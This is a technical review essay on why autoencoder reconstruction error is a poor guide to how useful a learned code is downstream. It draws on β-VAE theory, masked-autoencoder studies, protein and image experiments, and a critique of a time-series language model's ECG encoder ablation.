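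Tschannen and colleagues used encoders that are invertible whatever their weights, so an exact decoder always exists and no information is lost. They trained these encoders to maximize an estimate of the information shared by the top and bottom halves of an image. A linear classifier became more accurate on the encoded images than on raw pixels, although the true amount of shared information could not change. When they trained the same architecture to make the linear classifier's job as hard as possible, accuracy fell well below the raw-pixel level. In a thought experiment, they suggest that a linear classifier would probably do worse on the raw bits of a PNG file, which compresses an image without loss, than on the image's pixels.

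This example shows that lossless codes can differ greatly in usefulness, but it was constructed deliberately, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces the bad ones. The blog post *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025) gives a reason to expect milder problems in practice, which is that neural networks tend to learn fairly simple functions. For example, the codes of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, look like noisy, low-resolution pictures in which the animals from the original images are still recognisable. Reconstruction error doesn't measure this resemblance, and it would be just as low for a scrambled version of the same code if the decoder could unscramble it.

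### Why training does not fix the code

Let T be any reversible transformation of the code. Replace the encoder f with one that applies f and then T, and replace the decoder g with one that undoes T and then applies g. The new pair returns

g(T⁻¹(T(f(x)))) = g(f(x))

which is what the old pair returned, so the error is the same on every input. For the linear autoencoders of the previous section, T can only be a linear mixing, and a linear probe can undo it. With deep networks T can be nonlinear, like the multiplication by the sign of a, and a linear probe may then fail.

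The decoder has to be powerful enough to undo T. A linear decoder could not recover b from (a, c). Since b is uncorrelated with both numbers, the decoder's best guess for b would be 0, and the squared error would rise from 0 to 1. Training with a weak decoder therefore favors encoders that keep information in a simple form, and this pressure lessens as the decoder gets stronger. This may be part of why masked autoencoders pair a large encoder with a small decoder. Ghandikota, in *The 'Ill-Posed' Reconstruction Gap of Masked Autoencoders*, a Brown University thesis, notes that a small decoder leaves most of the processing to the encoder. But if the decoder is too weak, the error becomes a poor guide in another way, because the reconstruction can be bad even when the code is good, as Alberti and colleagues point out.

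A flexible decoder also allows changes to the code that are not exactly reversible. Ghandikota examines the decoder's Jacobian, the table of how fast each output changes as each code number changes. The outputs hardly change when the code moves in some directions. A short shift in such a direction barely changes the reconstruction error, but it can change a probe's prediction in proportion to the shift.

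For example, suppose the input records the label as +0.01 or −0.01. The encoder sends +1 or −1, and the decoder multiplies it by 0.01. A probe that reads the encoder's +1 or −1 is right every time. If the encoder sent a random sign instead, the decoder would be off by 0.02 on half the inputs. That would add only 0.0002 to the average squared error, compared with a variance of 100 in a, but the probe's accuracy would fall to 50%.

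Ghandikota's argument holds only for shifts small enough that the Jacobian stays roughly constant. It also assumes that the direction the probe relies on is random with respect to the decoder's flat directions. If the probe didn't use the flat directions, moving along them wouldn't hurt its accuracy. The next section covers the 586 masked autoencoders Ghandikota trained to see how much accuracy varies at a given error.

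One response is to use separate decoders for training the encoder and for reconstruction. *Generative modelling in latent space* describes a 2019 design that does this. An auxiliary decoder trains the encoder, while the main decoder learns to reconstruct without sending any gradient back to the encoder. The reconstruction error of such a system is a better measure of the main decoder than of how well a classifier could use the code.

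### β as a price on information

The codes discussed so far could carry any amount of information, but a β-VAE penalizes this information. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017) write the training loss as D + βR in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*. The distortion D is the average reconstruction term, and the rate R is the average KL term, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). At the optimum, one more nat of rate would reduce the distortion by β nats.

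Alemi and colleagues also relate both quantities to the mutual information between the input X and the code Z:

H − D ≤ I(X; Z) ≤ R

H is the entropy of the data, which no model can change. The left-hand inequality is a good reason to use reconstruction error as a proxy, because it shows that a code with low distortion must carry a lot of information about the input. But that information may not concern the label, and a downstream model with limited capacity may not be able to use it.

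The total loss is an even weaker guide to downstream accuracy. At β = 1 the loss is D + R, and a sufficiently powerful model can reach the minimum, H, by storing everything in the code (D = 0, R = H), by storing nothing and letting the decoder model the data by itself (R = 0, D = H), or by any mixture of the two.

Alemi and colleagues built data from a hidden binary variable, with one value about 70% of the time, and added noise so that an observation carried 0.5 nats of information about it. A standard VAE matched the data distribution perfectly, but its code had a rate of 0.0002 nats and mixed the two values together. When they trained the same model to keep distortion low at a rate of 0.5 nats, it reached a rate of 0.4999 nats and matched the data just as well, and its code separated the two values into clusters of about 70% and 30%.

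To see which information a higher β removes, consider a single coordinate that follows a bell curve with variance λ. Rate-distortion theory gives the smallest squared error a code of r nats can achieve, λe⁻²ʳ, so each extra bit can cut the error to a quarter. If the decoder's noise has variance s², the distortion is the squared error divided by 2s², plus a constant. The loss for this coordinate is then

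λe⁻²ʳ / (2s²) + βr

The first small amount of information reduces the distortion by λ/s² per nat and adds a penalty of β per nat, so it is worth including only if λ > βs². Each further amount reduces the distortion by less, and the encoder stops adding information when the remaining squared error has fallen to βs², which takes ½ log₂(λ / βs²) bits. If λ is below βs², the code drops the coordinate and the error is its full variance, λ.

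*Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (Wang and Ziyin, 2022) proves this threshold for β-VAEs with a linear encoder and decoder. *Multi-Rate VAE* (Bae, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the solution for s² = 1, where the squared decoder weight for each direction is max(λ − β, 0).

Now let b follow a bell curve with variance 1 instead of taking only two values, and keep a's variance at 100. With decoder noise of variance 1, the rule gives:

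| β | Bits kept about a | Bits kept about b | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.82 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 3.03 | 0 | 2.5 |

Suppose the label is the sign of b. At β = 0.5, a classifier that reads the noisy code is right 75% of the time, and one that reads the encoder's noise-free mean is always right. At β = 1.5, both are right only 50% of the time, no better than chance, because the code no longer contains b.

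Now suppose the label is the sign of a. Raising β from 0.5 to 1.5 lowers accuracy on the noisy code only from about 97.7% to 96.1%, and the noise-free mean always gives the right label at both settings. The higher β may even help a classifier trained on a handful of examples, because it removes b from the code. At β = 0.5, b accounts for a third of the total variance of the code's means although it is unrelated to the label, and such a classifier could easily mistake a chance pattern in b for a real one.

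The reconstruction error rises from 1.0 to 2.5 regardless of which label matters, so it can't be used to choose the better β. Wang and Ziyin suggest that losing some directions this way may be desirable because it removes noise, though losing all of them never is.

β removes directions in order of variance, smallest first, which is the order in which PCA drops them. Shortening the code leaves the surviving directions intact, whereas raising β also adds error to those it keeps. As with PCA, the units matter: at twice the scale, b would have a variance of 4 and the code would keep it at β = 1.5. Because the threshold is β times s², halving the decoder's noise variance has the same effect on it as halving β.

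The theory is for linear models, but Wang and Ziyin found that it predicted the behaviour of nonlinear ones fairly well. For handwritten digits and a code of five numbers, the predicted thresholds for β were 2.57, 2.84, 3.25, 3.74 and 5.12. As β passed them, the generated digits became blurrier and less varied, and the code collapsed completely at about 5. This effect may matter less for image tokenizers, where, according to *Generative modelling in latent space*, developers usually set the weight of the KL term several orders of magnitude below 1. At that level, the term mainly keeps the code's numbers within a reasonable range, and the size of the code limits the information. A later section describes measurements at a range of β values in a language model that reads time series.

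### When a generator has to predict the code

When a generator produces the code, its mistakes pass through the decoder into the output, on top of the decoder's own error. *Wasserstein-2 Generative Networks* (2019) includes a theorem that separates the two sources of error:

W₂(generated, real) ≤ L√ε + √(½ E‖x − g(f(x))‖²)

W₂ is a distance between two collections of data, based on how far the items of one must move to turn it into the other. The last term is the decoding error, which depends on the usual reconstruction error. The term before it is the prediction error, where ε is the squared distance between the generator's codes and the encoder's codes, and L is the largest factor by which the decoder can magnify a change in the code.

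In an invented example with L = 2, a coarse code has a decoding error of 0.10 and the generator's codes are off by √ε = 0.05, so the bound is 0.10 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.20. A finer code cuts the decoding error to 0.04 but is harder to predict, so √ε rises to 0.15 and the bound rises to 0.04 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.34. Anyone choosing by reconstruction error would take the finer code, despite its higher bound.

The theorem gives an upper limit, so it doesn't show which of two tokenizers is better. The two errors may partly cancel, and the bound may be loose for one tokenizer and tight for another. *LIFT* (2026), which models how cells develop, has a similar bound and describes it as an estimate from the triangle inequality, not an exact split of the squared error.

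Finer codes are often harder to predict because they contain more information. A grid of 32 by 32 symbols from a list of 512 holds at most 9,216 bits. A list of 16,384 entries raises the limit to 14,336 bits, and the generator has to model any extra information the code holds. *Generative modelling in latent space* gives the example of a dog in a field. A code that records the exact position of every blade of grass gives a lower squared error than one that records only "grass here". But the positions are close to random, so a generator would use capacity on details that no viewer would miss.

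The form of the information also matters for a generator, as it did for the linear probe. Entropy coding, the last step in formats such as JPEG, shortens a file by giving common patterns shorter bit strings. This step is lossless, so it doesn't change the reconstruction error. But it removes most of the regularities a generator would use to predict the compressed sequence, and a small change in the image can alter much of that sequence.

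Reconstruction scores also test the decoder only on codes that came from the encoder. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Visual Tokenizers with Generator-Free Diagnostics of Learnability*, explain that the codes that decode well may form a thin set or several separate regions, so a slightly wrong code from a generator can decode to an image with artefacts. This corresponds to a large L in the bound above. They check for it by interpolating linearly between the codes of two similar images and scoring how realistic the decoded images are.

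The opposite fault, called token neglect, occurs when the decoder ignores changes in part of the code. L is then small in those directions, but the generator still has to learn to predict numbers that barely affect the decoder's output.

Prediction error is no better than reconstruction error as the only criterion, because a code that is the same for every image is easy to predict but useless to decode. The best balance between the two errors also depends on the generator, since a more powerful one can handle a finer code. An ideal generator would match the encoder's codes exactly, making ε zero and leaving only the decoding error. So one tokenizer may be better for a small generator and another for a large one, even though each tokenizer's reconstruction error stays the same. *Generative modelling in latent space* reported in 2025 that developers had no reliable way to measure how easy a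 code is to model without repeatedly training fairly large generators.

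## Experiments on images and proteins: equal or lower error, different accuracy

If squared error favours the directions in which pixels vary most, its effect on classification depends on how much information about an image's class lies in those directions. Balestriero and LeCun measured this without training an autoencoder. They computed the principal components of several image datasets and filtered every image to keep only the highest-variance or only the lowest-variance components. They trained a ResNet9, a small convolutional network, to classify the filtered images and tested it on images filtered the same way.

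On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the network reached 45% accuracy with the top components, which hold 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the bottom components, which hold 20%. The two shares add up to more than 100% because both sets contain the components between the 80% and 90% marks. So the network lost more accuracy from missing the last 10% of the variance than from missing the first 80%. The bottom components also gave higher accuracy on the other photographic datasets, but not on images without a background, such as handwritten digits.

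This comparison matches the sets by variance, not by the number of components. Relatively few components hold 90% of the variance in photographs, so the bottom set probably has far more components. That may explain much of its advantage, since on TinyImageNet a high-variance component helped a linear classifier about as much as a low-variance one. The experiment shows that images stripped of most of their variance can still be good for classification, but not that an encoder with a short code should keep the bottom components.

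An autoencoder whose code is long enough to hold both the top and bottom components still learns the top ones first, as the theory predicts. Balestriero and LeCun tracked deep autoencoders through training and found that the bottom components appeared in the reconstructions exponentially more slowly than the top ones. This could explain why reconstructions look good long before the code is useful, and why the ImageNet accuracy of a masked autoencoder (MAE) is still rising after 1,600 epochs (passes through the training images).

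### Networks with the same error

If the components that help a classifier contribute so little to the error, two networks could have the same error even if only one encodes those components well. Balestriero and LeCun built such pairs using Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They trained one autoencoder on reconstruction alone. They trained a second with the same settings, but also fed its code to a linear classifier and added the classifier's loss to the training objective. The extra loss barely changed the reconstruction error on training or validation images, yet at a given error, accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. A nonlinear classifier also did much better on the second autoencoder's code, so the first one's code was not just hard for a linear classifier to use.

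The twin had access to labels, unlike an ordinary autoencoder. The pairs therefore show that very different codes can have the same reconstruction error, but not that two developers training ordinary autoencoders would get accuracies 40 points apart.

Ghandikota, whose senior thesis Balestriero supervised, tried the same idea on 586 masked autoencoders. Each learned to fill in the hidden 75% of Imagenette photographs over 200 epochs. Ghandikota paired two encoders, with about 22 and 86 million parameters, with five decoders ranging from a single linear layer to small transformers, and used three learning rates. The training loss was

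L = reconstruction error + α · classification loss

with 13 values of α from −1 to 1. A positive α pushes the encoder towards a code that reveals the class, a negative α pushes it away from one, and α = 0 is ordinary masked training.

For each of the ten encoder-decoder combinations, Ghandikota grouped the results by validation error into bins 0.01 wide and compared the highest and lowest accuracies within a bin. The gaps ranged from 55.6 to 64.9 percentage points and averaged 62.5. The rank correlation between error and accuracy was between about −0.22 and +0.19 for every combination. It would be −1 if lower error always meant higher accuracy.

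These spans come mostly from varying α. Accuracy ended at roughly 73% to 75% when α was positive and at 9% to 11%, about chance for ten classes, when it was negative. Because α changes accuracy a lot and error very little, varying it produces a wide spread in accuracy and a weak correlation between accuracy and error. The spread shows how much accuracy can differ at similar error, but ordinary training may produce a much smaller spread.

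The runs with α = 0 should represent ordinary training, but Ghandikota reports 9% to 11% accuracy for them too, although a figure caption in the thesis places them between the other two groups. Chance-level accuracy would be surprising, because masked training on photographs normally gives a far better code. The probe may be the reason. Ghandikota describes a linear probe that trains alongside the encoder on the loss that α multiplies. If the reported accuracies come from this probe, then however good the code is, the probe learns nothing at α = 0 and learns to give wrong answers at negative α. That would also explain why accuracy jumped between α = 0 and α = 0.0001, the smallest positive value. The Adam optimiser rescales gradients, so a tiny weight on the loss would hardly slow the probe's learning. In that case the spans would exaggerate the differences between the codes, and a fresh probe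 trained on each frozen encoder would give a fairer figure.

The correlations are also based on less data than their tiny p-values suggest. Ghandikota pooled the validation results from every epoch, which turned 80 runs of one combination into 16,000 points, even though successive epochs of one run are far from independent.

Ghandikota recommends a low-capacity decoder when probe accuracy matters more than crisp reconstructions. The evidence is the sum of each bin's span times its width, which was 5 to 14 times larger with transformer decoders than with linear ones. But the spans were nearly as large with a linear decoder (55.6 and 63.5 points), so most of the difference in the sum seems to come from the wider range of errors that the transformer runs covered.

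### Runs without labels

Studies that kept labels out of the encoder's training give a better idea of how often the two scores part in practice. In 2017, Alberti and colleagues trained ten configurations of a small convolutional autoencoder on six datasets: two of digits, one of small photographs and three of historical manuscripts, in which the task is to label each pixel. They then trained two kinds of classifier on the frozen codes. These are their correlations between reconstruction error (measured as Euclidean distance) and accuracy, where an asterisk marks a result that is not statistically significant:

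| Dataset | Linear classifier | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.67* | −0.75* |
| SVHN (digits) | 0.43* | −0.54* |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.40* | −0.78 |
| Parzival (manuscript) | −0.08* | −0.47 |
| Saint Gall (manuscript) | 0.13 | −0.56 |
| George Washington (manuscript) | 0.02* | −0.38 |

The sign of the correlation between reconstruction error and accuracy varied mainly with the classifier. With the neural network, lower error went with higher accuracy on all six datasets, significantly so on four. With the linear classifier, there was little relation, or lower error went weakly with lower accuracy. This is roughly what one would expect if a lower error means that the code contains more information, but not necessarily in a form that a linear classifier can use. Alberti and colleagues concluded instead that there was no correlation, since the signs varied and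 many results were not significant. Ten configurations is a small sample, and the pattern did not hold after they fine-tuned the encoders, when the neural network's correlation was −0.95 on CIFAR-10 and +0.42 on Parzival.

Fine-tuning could also raise both accuracy and reconstruction error. Alberti and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder for classification and then retrained the decoder, which no longer reproduced the stains on one manuscript page. Omitting the stains made the reconstruction worse, but they don't help label the writing.

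Detlefsen, Hauberg and Boomsma (2020), in *What is a meaningful representation of protein sequences?*, trained autoencoders on the amino-acid sequences of proteins, with codes of 10 to 10,000 numbers. They used the codes to predict how stable a protein is, to predict how brightly variants of a fluorescent protein glow, and to assign proteins to 1,195 known folds. Reconstruction of held-out proteins improved up to 10,000 numbers, steeply until about 500 and only slightly after that, but performance on all three tasks began to fall somewhere between 500 and 1,000.

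A likely cause of the decline is that the tasks had few labelled examples. A predictor that takes 10,000 inputs has many more weights to fit than one that takes 500, and here the additional inputs carried little new information. Overfitting by the autoencoder can't explain the decline, because the held-out proteins did not overlap with the training set. Detlefsen and colleagues say the exact behaviour will depend on the task and the amount of data, so with more labels the decline would probably start at a larger number of inputs.

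In their study, reconstruction was a good objective for learning the code, although it was a poor way to choose the code's length. The autoencoder's code had a correlation of 0.79 with measured stability, compared with 0.42 for the average of the separate codes of a protein's amino acids. It was also more accurate on fold assignment (41% against 27%).

Longer training can also lower reconstruction error without improving accuracy. When Medina Moreira and colleagues trained plain autoencoders on photographs, the probe's accuracy on their transformer peaked after only six epochs, while the error on held-out images kept falling. A developer who kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation error would have kept an encoder with lower probe accuracy. These results come from a single random seed. They also fit poorly with the idea that networks learn the useful features last, which would suggest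 that accuracy keeps rising as the error falls. These networks may have learned the low-variance components late, but in a form the linear probe could not use.

Bisulco and colleagues varied the model size, patch size and masking ratio of masked autoencoders, and found that reconstruction error did not predict accuracy, either with a linear probe or after fine-tuning. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, because hiding more of an image makes it harder to fill in, so models with different masking ratios are scored on different tasks. The comparison is fairer for encoder size, and larger encoders did have both lower error and better probe accuracy.

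### How good the codes are

Reconstruction with masking does produce strong encoders. Balestriero and LeCun report that masking raises ImageNet accuracy from about 50% to a little over 70%, and that fine-tuning brings it to 84%. In *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*, Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026) studied an MAE trained without labels. Images of the same class began to cluster at around the ninth or tenth of its 12 layers, and the codes of different classes moved further apart with depth. After fine-tuning, accuracy was about 90% on slightly blurred images and 81% on the most heavily blurred ones. They tested only ten classes, which makes these accuracies higher than they would be with more classes.

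A linear probe may understate what an MAE has learned. *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC* (2026) compares encoders on a very small dataset with similar-looking classes. The MAE did poorly with linear probes. With a random forest, a nonlinear classifier made of many decision trees, it had an AUC of 0.603, compared with 0.497 for DINOv3, a recent joint-embedding model. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and both results are weak. The encoders also had different training data.

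Part of the difficulty is that the largest components of the code may be unrelated to the image's content. In *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations*, Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues (2026) found that leading components of MAE codes encode a patch's position, such as left or right, top or bottom. These components respond to synthetic noise much as they do to photographs. Suppressing them, with no further training, improved segmentation and nearest-neighbour classification. The same components appeared in I-JEPA, which predicts the codes of hidden regions instead of their pixels, but not in DINO, which does no masked prediction, so masking seems to be responsible rather than pixel reconstruction.

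### The gap with joint embedding

Published encoders differ in size, data and training time, so it is hard to tell how much the objective matters. In *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources*, Englert and Dubbelman (2026) trained the same encoder on the same videos for 80,000 updates with each objective. They then froze it and trained small task-specific networks on top. DINOv2 matches the codes of different views of an image and also predicts the codes of hidden patches.

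| Objective | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation (ADE20K) | Camera rotation | Point tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 62.2 | 25.0 | 45.2 | 66.0 |
| I-JEPA | 48.3 | 14.3 | 39.0 | 66.4 |
| MAE on single frames | 42.7 | 10.2 | 86.2 | 70.3 |
| MAE on video clips | 23.6 | 4.4 | 90.7 | 71.4 |

All the scores are percentages, and higher is better. The MAE trained on single frames scored almost 20 points lower than DINOv2 at naming objects, but far higher at estimating how the camera had turned between frames. That task depends on exact positions and edges, which are also needed to fill in pixels. Adding the MAE's loss to DINOv2's during training raised ImageNet accuracy slightly, to 62.8%, and improved five of the six image scores.

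The short schedule probably disadvantages the MAE, which keeps improving with training for much longer than most methods. The methods also use different amounts of computation for the same number of updates, because each processes a different amount of the input per update.

The gap narrows with far more data and computation. Yang, Li and colleagues (*In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, 2025) trained Pixio, an improved MAE, on two billion web images. They compared a 631-million-parameter version with an 841-million-parameter DINOv3. With both encoders frozen, Pixio had a lower error at estimating depth in indoor scenes (0.268 against 0.320) and a higher average score on robot-control tasks (78.4 against 75.3). The two scored about the same on ADE20K segmentation with a linear classifier (50.2 against 50.3). DINOv3 still led on ImageNet with a linear probe, although the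 difference shrank considerably when Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the last block of each encoder.

The training data explain some of that remaining lead. ImageNet pictures made up 10% of DINOv3's training images, and Yang and colleagues did not deliberately include any. In a smaller experiment, their design scored 77.2% on ImageNet with a nearest-neighbour classifier after training on ImageNet alone, compared with 59.5% after training on the web images. But training on the web images gave better depth estimates.

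Two changes that Yang and colleagues made to the MAE improved its nearest-neighbour accuracy, though they probably affect reconstruction error in opposite ways. Deepening the decoder from 8 to 32 blocks raised accuracy from 35.3% to 55.8%, and hiding patches in two-by-two blocks instead of singly added 19 points to the original design. A deeper decoder normally lowers the error, as Bisulco and colleagues found, whereas larger hidden blocks should raise it because the model can no longer copy from a neighbouring patch. Someone choosing designs by reconstruction error would probably have adopted the deeper decoder and rejected the larger blocks. Accuracy fell when the decoder became too large or the hidden blocks reached eight by eight patches.

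The decoder result conflicts with Ghandikota's advice to keep decoders small and complicates the argument that a weak decoder keeps the code simple. Yang and colleagues suspect that when the decoder is too shallow, the last layers of the encoder do some of the decoding. In a 32-block encoder from the original MAE, the best features came from around block 20, so probing only the final layer would have underestimated what the encoder had learned.

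### What the designs can establish

Joint-embedding models have no reconstruction error, so comparing them with autoencoders measures how good reconstruction is as a training objective but can't show whether the autoencoder with the lowest error is also the most accurate downstream. Pairs of models with equal error but different accuracy do help answer that question, and a single sound pair refutes the claim that error determines accuracy. But these pairs don't show how much accuracy a developer would typically lose by choosing the model with the lowest error.

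Estimating that would require training many autoencoders without labels, varying only settings that developers choose between, repeating each with several seeds, and fitting a new probe to every frozen encoder. It would also require comparing error with accuracy separately within each masking ratio and patch size. The ten configurations that Alberti and colleagues trained come fairly close to this design, but their networks had at most about 4,000 parameters, while the smaller of Ghandikota's two encoders has 22 million.

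## A controlled test in a language model that reads time series

Parker and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University built nine versions of TsLLM's encoder-decoder, varying only settings that developers choose between and pretraining the encoder without labels. They connected each version to the same small language model and gave all nine systems the same training budget. They compared each version's reconstruction error with the share of questions about electrocardiograms that its system answered correctly. The version with the lowest error did not produce the most accurate system.

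### From a heart trace to the language model

A language model can also take a signal as plain text, digit by digit, but this tends to work badly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMTA*, tested eight general-purpose models on tasks that combine signals with text and images or video. They attributed much of the difficulty to the length of signals written as digits, and one model ran out of memory on every robotics example. *Beyond Tokenization* (2026) reports that a 0.6-billion-parameter model with a trained signal encoder filled in missing readings with just over a quarter of the error of DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek-V3.2 is far larger, but it received the series as text and had no training on the task.

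TsLLM's encoder turns every 32 readings of a lead (0.32 seconds) into 12 numbers. The encoder and decoder are both plain 16-layer networks. Parker and colleagues pretrained them together on 50 million series from 88 domains, including healthcare, finance and industrial sensors. They raised the penalty weight β along an S-shaped curve, so that the network learned to reconstruct before the penalty became strong enough to remove the information from the code.

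The adapter then converts each code into a vector like those the language model uses for words. It computes

y = softmax(x Q Kᵀ) V

Here x is a patch's code, Q maps it to the width of the word vectors, and K and V each hold 1,024 vectors of that width. The adapter compares the mapped code with every vector in K, and the softmax turns the 1,024 scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output y is the average of the vectors in V under those weights. K and V start as a sample of the model's word vectors, so at first the output for every patch is a weighted average of word vectors.

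Training the full system takes one billion tokens for only the adapter and scale layers, nine billion for all parameters, and 20 billion of prompts paired with responses. To compare encoders, Parker and colleagues cut training to ten billion tokens and replaced the seven-billion-parameter language model with the smallest SmolLM2, which has about 135 million parameters.

### The questions

The test questions come from *ECG-QA*, a benchmark that Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) built on the PTB-XL recordings. They filled in 70 question templates using cardiologists' annotations and measurements of the traces, and put no patient's recordings in both the training and test sets. Yes-or-no questions are called "verify", two-option questions "choose" and open questions "query". Only exact matches count, so a query answer that lists two of three kinds of noise scores zero.

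The answers come from a fixed list of 103, which makes the benchmark closer to classification than to conversation. *QuAnTS* (Divo, Kraus and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about earlier datasets, and its own questions about human movement also call for free-text answers.

A model can get many ECG questions right without the ECG. When Oh and colleagues trained a model on the questions alone, it scored 67.7% on verify, 31.0% on choose and 24.0% on query questions, an average of 40.9%. The full TsLLM averaged 65.0% over the same three types, while *Q-Heart* (2025), a system designed for ECG questions, averaged 61.4%.

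### Nine encoder-decoders, two scores

The baseline has a patch length of 32, a peak β of 1.5 and 16 layers. Each other version changes one setting. The token counts below assume 1,000 readings in each of the 12 leads.

| Version | Signal tokens per recording | Reconstruction MSE | Question accuracy | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 375 | 0.217 | 55.9% | |
| Patch length 16 | 750 | 0.151 | 54.1% | −1.8 |
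| Patch length 64 | 188 | 0.308 | 53.5% | −2.4 |
| β = 1.0 | 375 | 0.173 | 55.5% | −0.4 |
| β = 1.8 | 375 | 0.367 | 55.3% | −0.6 |
| Plain autoencoder | 375 | 0.005 | 54.0% | −1.9 |
| Quantised code | 375 | 0.432 | 51.8% | −4.1 |
| 12 layers | 375 | 0.217 | 55.6% | −0.3 |
| 48 layers | 375 | 0.216 | 54.9% | −1.0 |

Patch length changes two things at once. With 12 numbers per patch, a length of 16 keeps 0.75 numbers per reading, a length of 32 keeps 0.375 and a length of 64 keeps about 0.19. The shorter patch therefore gives the language model twice as much code as the baseline, in twice as many tokens. It reduced the error by 30%, but accuracy fell by 1.8 points. The longer patch raised the error by 42% and lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, so on this setting the best accuracy lies in the middle. (The paper's own statistics on its training data imply 768 signal tokens per PTB-XL recording,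 about twice the figure in the table. The absolute counts may therefore be off, but the ratios between patch lengths would stay the same.)

Raising β from 1.0 to 1.8 more than doubled the reconstruction error, from 0.173 to 0.367, but changed accuracy by only 0.2 points. The baseline, with a β of 1.5, was slightly more accurate than either setting.

The plain autoencoder has no noise and no penalty on information. Its error is 43 times lower than the baseline's, but its accuracy is 1.9 points lower. It reconstructs almost perfectly from the same 12 numbers per patch, so nearly all of the baseline's error of 0.217 must come from the noise and the penalty, not the size of the code. Depth doesn't explain the error either, since 12 and 48 layers gave practically the same error as 16.

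The quantised code had the highest reconstruction error and the lowest accuracy. But higher error did not always mean lower accuracy, even among the poorer reconstructions. The version with β = 1.8 had a higher error than the one with 64-reading patches, yet its accuracy was 1.8 percentage points higher.

The differences are larger than they look next to the baseline's 56% accuracy, because much of that accuracy can be reached without the ECG. If a system can score about 41% from the questions alone, the baseline gets 15 points from the ECG. The plain autoencoder loses an eighth of those points, and the quantised code loses more than a quarter.

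The two scores also come from different data. Parker and colleagues measured error on the encoder-decoder's validation data and accuracy on ECGs. They had trained the encoder-decoder on general time series, and an encoder that does well on electricity demand may do worse on heartbeats, so errors on ECGs alone could rank the nine versions differently. Even on ECGs, overall reconstruction scores can mask short deflections that matter for diagnosis, as *Compact and Decodable Electrocardiogram Text for Large Language Models* (2026) warns.

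### Which gaps are larger than chance

Parker and colleagues report one accuracy per version, with no repeated seeds, margins of error or count of the test questions. The benchmark's test set has 41,093 questions about single recordings, which allows a rough estimate of the noise. If the accuracy is an average over the three question types, as in the main TsLLM results, and the questions are independent, its standard error would be about 0.25 points. The difference between two independent systems would then have a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.7 points. The margin is usually smaller when both systems answer the same questions. But the questions share only about 3,200 recordings, and questions about the same recording are not independent, which tends to make the margin larger.

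Accuracy also varies between training runs. Oh and colleagues trained their main models with three seeds and found 95% intervals of ±0.4 to ±0.8 points across the three question types. As a rough check, the versions with 12, 16 and 48 layers in the TsLLM table have almost identical reconstruction errors, but their accuracies span a full point. Either depth affects the code in a way that reconstruction error doesn't measure, or runs differ by about a point by chance.

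On this evidence, the gaps of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 points are indistinguishable from zero, and the 1.0-point gap for 48 layers is doubtful. The losses of 1.8 to 2.4 points for the two patch lengths and the plain autoencoder are probably real, but each comes from a single run. The quantised code's loss is the best supported, because Parker and colleagues also found it in a SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters, where accuracy fell from 59.6% to 52.4%.

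The baseline's lead over all eight alternatives may also be partly a selection effect. Parker and colleagues chose its patch length of 32 through ablation studies. If they used these same questions to choose it, the baseline's score probably includes some luck, and a fresh run might score a little lower.

The 135-million-parameter SmolLM2 scored 55.9% in the encoder comparison but 58.4% in a separate comparison of language models, apparently with the same encoder. This 2.5-point difference is as large as most of the gaps in the table. A longer training run could explain it, since Parker and colleagues state the ten-billion-token budget only for the encoder comparison.

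### Why a better copy might give worse answers

Parker and colleagues conclude that the language model benefits from "semantic abstraction over signal-level precision". They argue that a penalised code drops fine detail and keeps the structure that matters, while a near-perfect copy leaves the language model to find that structure itself. The plain autoencoder's result fits this account, but the β results give it little support. If abstraction caused the benefit, accuracy should depend on the strength of the penalty, but it hardly changed between β = 1.0 and β = 1.8.

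"Semantic" also seems too strong for a code that covers 0.32 seconds. At 70 beats a minute, a heartbeat takes about 0.86 seconds, so no patch contains a whole beat. The language model has to combine many patches to detect a rhythm, whichever encoder it uses. The paper doesn't include a linear probe on the codes for a few diagnoses, which would show whether the penalised code makes medical information easier to extract.

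Sequence length is a good alternative explanation for the result with 16-reading patches. TsLLM feeds the leads to the language model one after another, so the same heartbeat appears in successive leads about 31 tokens apart with the baseline and 62 apart with the shorter patch. Parker and colleagues also note in an appendix that shorter patches shift complexity to the language model. *ELF* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent evidence from a system with no encoder-decoder. It cuts each ECG into 50 pieces and passes each piece through a single linear layer into the language model. Using 100 shorter pieces slightly lowered accuracy on a related set of ECG questions, so more tokens can fail to help even where reconstruction plays no part. But the plain autoencoder produces exactly as many tokens as the baseline, so length can't explain its lower accuracy.

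*Adapter fit* might explain it. The KL penalty keeps the numbers in a VAE's code close to mean 0 and spread 1, but nothing controls the scale of a plain autoencoder's code. Scale matters because the adapter uses a softmax. If the scores going into it were ten times larger, it could put almost all its weight on one of the 1,024 vectors, and slightly different patches would then become the same input to the language model. The adapter clearly matters, since replacing it with a linear layer in the 360-million-parameter system lowered the score by 3.8 points, twice the drop from using the plain autoencoder. Parker and colleagues do not report retuning the adapter for each encoder or rescaling the autoencoder's code. This explanation seems at least as plausible as abstraction, and it would be easy to test.

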